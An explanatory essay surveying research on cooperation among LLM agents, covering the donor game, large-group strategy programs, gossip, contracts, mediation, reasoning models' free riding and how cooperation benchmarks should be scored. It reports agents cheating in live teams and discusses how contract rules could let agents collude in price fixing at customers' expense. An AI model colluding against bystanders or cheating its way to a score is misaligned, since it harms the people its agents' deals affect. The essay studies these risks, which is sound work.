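Some of the failures in *Worse Together* would probably be harder to catch with a single-agent test. The paper covers 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. In each scenario, it compares one coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user has their own agent. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. Among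 Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The coordinator has an advantage because it sees every user's request from the start, so the gap alone doesn't show that the teams' results were unpredictable. The group food orders and bookings are better evidence. One user would make a specific request, such as wanting only a side dish, and some agent would eventually place the order for everyone. In at least 94% of cases, someone had sent that agent the request in time. But the request had reached the agent's context, the text the model reads, in only 47% to 67% of cases, because agents were checking out before reading their messages.

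When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read everything, the agent honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. An evaluator who gives one agent all the relevant messages and asks it to order dinner removes the delay that caused the failures.

Single-agent tests may still be enough if they reproduce the social context in which the agent will act, including what it knows about the other agents and when it learns this. Ordinary tests don't do this. Evaluators would also have to know which parts of the context matter, and watching a group is one way to find out. For example, Vaid traced early cheating to the sentence about acceptance only after a third of the agents in live teams had cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty.

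## Building benchmarks for cooperation

Vallinder and Hughes hoped that the donor game would lead to a new class of benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare models. These would be cheap to run, easy to interpret, and able to measure how a group of agents behaves over the long term. They released their code with the paper, and Hughes told Cognitive Revolution that anyone curious about a new model could test it by changing an API key, the password that lets a program use a model.

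They also suggested letting agents discuss strategies before the game or negotiate each donation, and letting recipients write reviews of donors so that reputations would spread by gossip. Hughes wanted to try public goods games, in which people decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and to add human players. People in his earlier experiments had needed to master a game controller, but in a text game they can type a donation. He thought including people would help show whether the results apply outside the laboratory, and whether people become more or less generous among different kinds of agents.

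Vallinder said in the same interview that he was already trying out two kinds of communication and planned much more work of this kind. In April 2026 he still described himself on his website as a researcher on the cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents, and the paper he linked to was the 2024 one. Other researchers carried out the extensions described below, none of which included human players.

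### When cooperation is the problem

Suppose two stalls sell the same umbrella, which costs them £6. Each can charge £10 or £9, and 100 customers will buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge £10, each sells 50 umbrellas and makes £200. If one drops to £9, it sells all 100 and makes £300, while the other makes nothing. If both charge £9, each makes £150. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, and "cooperating" means keeping the price at £10. If both do so rather than charge £9, they make £100 more between them, all of it paid by their customers.

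Everyone affected by a donation in the donor game is a player, so it is good when the group gets richer. But a benchmark that scored agents by their average earnings in the umbrella game would give its highest score to agents that formed a cartel at their customers' expense.

Vallinder and Hughes raise price fixing and end their paper with the open question of how developers can build agents that evolve cooperation when it benefits society, but refuse to collude against people's norms, laws or interests. Labenz suggested in the interview that the distinction depends partly on who is judging, and Vallinder agreed. It is clear enough in the umbrella example, where one only has to count the customers' losses, but harder to draw when people disagree about whose losses matter. Workers who bargain together for higher wages also raise a price, and many countries protect their right to do it.

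A benchmark could test for this with pairs of games that have identical payoffs for the agents. The gains would come from useful work in one game and from a bystander's losses in the other. A good agent would cooperate only in the first. The donor game alone can't distinguish such an agent from one that cooperates with anyone on anything.

### Hundreds of agents, with strategies in code

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest extension of the 2024 experiment. The donor game needs a new answer from the model for every donation, so large groups require many model calls. Willis and colleagues instead ask a model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short Python program, which makes all the decisions. A developer can also read the program and reject it before anyone uses it.

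The prompt asks for either a Collective strategy, which puts the group first, or a Selfish one, which puts the player first. The prompt represents users who give their agents a general direction and leave the details to the model. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs for each combination of attitude, game and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

The programs play three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players keep a unit or put it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players give up one. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that grows back, unless they all take the larger share at once and destroy it. Players see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so nobody can build a reputation.

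Willis and colleagues propose three analyses. The first, behavioural fingerprinting, runs each program through every possible history of a four-player game lasting seven rounds, 5,461 in all. In the public goods game, Claude's Collective programs cooperated 68% of the time and its Selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini. These averages mostly reflect the final round, because three-quarters of the histories lead to a decision there. In every earlier round, Gemini's Selfish programs were far more cooperative than the others'.

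The self-play analysis mixes one model's Collective and Selfish programs in different proportions. It measures welfare efficiency, where 0% is the lowest total the group could earn and 100% is the highest. Gemini did well in the public goods game even when every program was Selfish. But in the common pool game, a group of 64 Gemini programs reached only 50% even when every program was Collective. A developer who tested Gemini on only one of these games would get the wrong idea about it.

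The last analysis simulates cultural evolution among 512 users, who each start with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After playing in random groups, each user compares earnings with another user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if the two earned the same, and rises to at most 73% if the other earned much more. A few users also switch at random. The table shows the population's final makeup after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

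| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% for collective risk is not a partial success, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%. Such a group scores above zero because the worst result in that game comes when contributors fall one short of the threshold and their contributions are wasted.

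Willis and colleagues think small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only Collective users, who earn so much that others copy them. If half of all users are Collective, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four, and practically never in a group of 64. Larger groups also faced a harder dilemma, because the pot doubles whatever the size of the group. A player gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of four, but only about 3% of it in a group of 64. Many real shared resources work this way, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the lower return from the effect of having more members.

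The simulated users also care only about earnings. Real users may stay with a familiar brand or not bother to switch, and they rarely know how well a stranger's assistant is doing. So Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

### Gossip, contracts and other rules

If large anonymous groups do badly, one remedy is to make them less anonymous. Zhu and colleagues objected to the accurate central record in the 2024 experiment and replaced it with gossip. After each decision in their donation game, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The message may be false, and recipients sometimes praised donors who had given them nothing.

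In a game with no fixed end, six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave anything, the others helped it at most 31% of the time.

This is a more realistic source of reputations than a perfect record, but it still relies on a central noticeboard that shows every message to everyone. The agents' prompts also explained how to work out whether cooperation was rational, and two of the models cooperated less without this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode and o4-mini cooperated fully with or without it.

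In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several sets of rules using the same models and games. They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, in four social dilemmas, and told each model to maximise its own points. A score of 0 means the players earned as much as they would if everyone defected, and 1 means as much as if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which users moved towards the models that earned most.

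| Rules | What they add | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | The same players keep meeting | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, short history | New partners see each other's recent games | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, long history | They also see how earlier partners behaved | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party move for them | 0.695 | 1.000 |
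| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the players agree to a contract under which a lone defector must give the other player 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve the same by promising to cooperate if both players delegate to it and to defect if only one does.

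With repetition, mediation or contracts in place, selection made cooperation almost universal here. In Willis and colleagues' large groups, where users copied whoever earned most, the same kind of pressure had made cooperation collapse. Competition between agents therefore doesn't have to erode cooperation, as long as the rules make cooperating profitable.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players could sustain cooperation under all four kinds of rules, so the theory doesn't explain why reputation did so badly. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that players can read the consequences of each move directly in a contract but have to interpret a history. The longer history, which resembles the trace in the donor game, did no better than the short one and perhaps did worse, though the margins of error overlap. Gossip may have worked better for Zhu and colleagues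 because each message includes a judgement as well as a fact. But Zhu's team used different models and games, so their results can't show whether gossip works better than contracts.

The average for contracts also hides differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Payments between players can't create points, so a score above 1 has to come at another player's expense. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts.

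### Do reasoning models find better norms?

Hughes hoped that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, would be able to distinguish justified punishment from selfishness, something Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently could not do. Most of the later evidence is about whether reasoning models cooperate at all.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five developers and found that reasoning lowered cooperation in every model family. In a public goods game, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed only 20% of the time. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000, and groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more by free riding, but the GPT-4o agents then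 contributed less and everyone's earnings fell. The effect was much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed 99% of the time without extended reasoning and 93% with it.

They also tested punishment. In one game, the model is shown B taking points from C and can pay to fine B. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and the reasoning model o1 59%, but the reasoning versions of Claude and DeepSeek punished slightly more often than the non-reasoning versions. B is always plainly in the wrong, so the game can't show whether a model would also punish B for taking points with good reason.

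Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, studied how small open models reason in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-8B often calculated the value of a single round. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 4*p* + 1 points on average and cooperating earns 3*p*, so the model defected. The algebra is correct for one round, but the match lasted 30 rounds against an opponent that responded to the model's moves. The researchers then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move in one round may not give the best total. Without the reminder, the model cooperated with generous opponents 53 percentage points more often than with exploitative ones. With the reminder, the gap was 80 points. The reminder didn't help the ordinary chat model they tried.

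The reasoning models also responded more strongly to reputation. They cooperated with well-regarded strangers 53 percentage points more often than with badly regarded ones, compared with 37 points for the chat models. But the reputation score was a form of image scoring, so someone who had refused to help a cheat would look like a cheat.

Reasoning seems to make models more sensitive to incentives, which can help or harm a group. In Zhu and colleagues' game, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode never cooperated without gossip and always cooperated with it. Selfish play also has other causes, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without reasoning almost always defected when players met only once.

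Testing Hughes's hope directly would take little work. A researcher could show a reasoning model two traces in which Ann gave Bob nothing, differing only in whether Bob had been generous or stingy before that. A model that recognizes justified punishment should give Ann more when Bob had been stingy.

### What should the score describe?

Giving each model a single cooperation score would mislead, because a model's cooperation can vary widely with the game and the instructions, as GPT-4o's did. It was the least generous model in the donor game. In Li and Shirado's public goods game it contributed 96% of the time, but in Tewolde and colleagues' version it contributed only about 20% of the time. In both versions a player got back half of whatever it put in, but Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise its own points and to reason before answering. Li and Shirado found that asking GPT-4o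 to reason in 15 steps was alone enough to cut its contributions to 33%. They cite Vallinder and Hughes among earlier work that found GPT-4o highly cooperative, although Vallinder and Hughes found the reverse.

In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, the prompt also affected cooperation more than the model did. Changing Claude's instruction from Collective to Selfish lowered cooperation by 60 points, while the largest difference between models with the same instruction was 29 points.

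Even with the prompt and the rules fixed, a model's score depends on which other models are playing. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second out of six when all the models were equally common, but second to last after users had moved to the more successful models. A useful benchmark would therefore report each score with the model, prompt, rules and other players that produced it. Developers could then compare models under the same rules, and platform owners could test different rules on the same set of models.

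There is a good case for paying more attention to the rules. A restaurant platform can't choose its customers' agents or rewrite their prompts, but it can charge £10 for every late cancellation. If an agent books ten tables for one dinner and cancels nine of them late, its user pays £90, whichever company built the agent. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each set of rules, based on the model cards that AI companies publish. It would state what the rules require and guarantee, how they performed in tests, and which safety failures the testers saw.

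But rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. The umbrella sellers could sign a contract under which anyone who undercuts the other pays £200. Undercutting would then earn £100 instead of £300, and both would keep their prices at £10. Tewolde and colleagues' proof covers this case too, because each seller prefers £200 to £150, and their scoring would give the result a perfect 1. Tewolde writes that evaluations must account for who benefits and who bears the costs, and says that his group is now studying whether rules can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier.

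Few tests of cooperation have reached the public leaderboards. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues looked through leaderboards that track hundreds of benchmarks, including Artificial Analysis and LLM Stats, and found only two entries on multi-agent systems. One was Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and the other was a set of tests of financial knowledge. Developers and public institutes may run other tests in private, but Hughes's argument that a poor score would push a developer to improve its model depends on the score being public.
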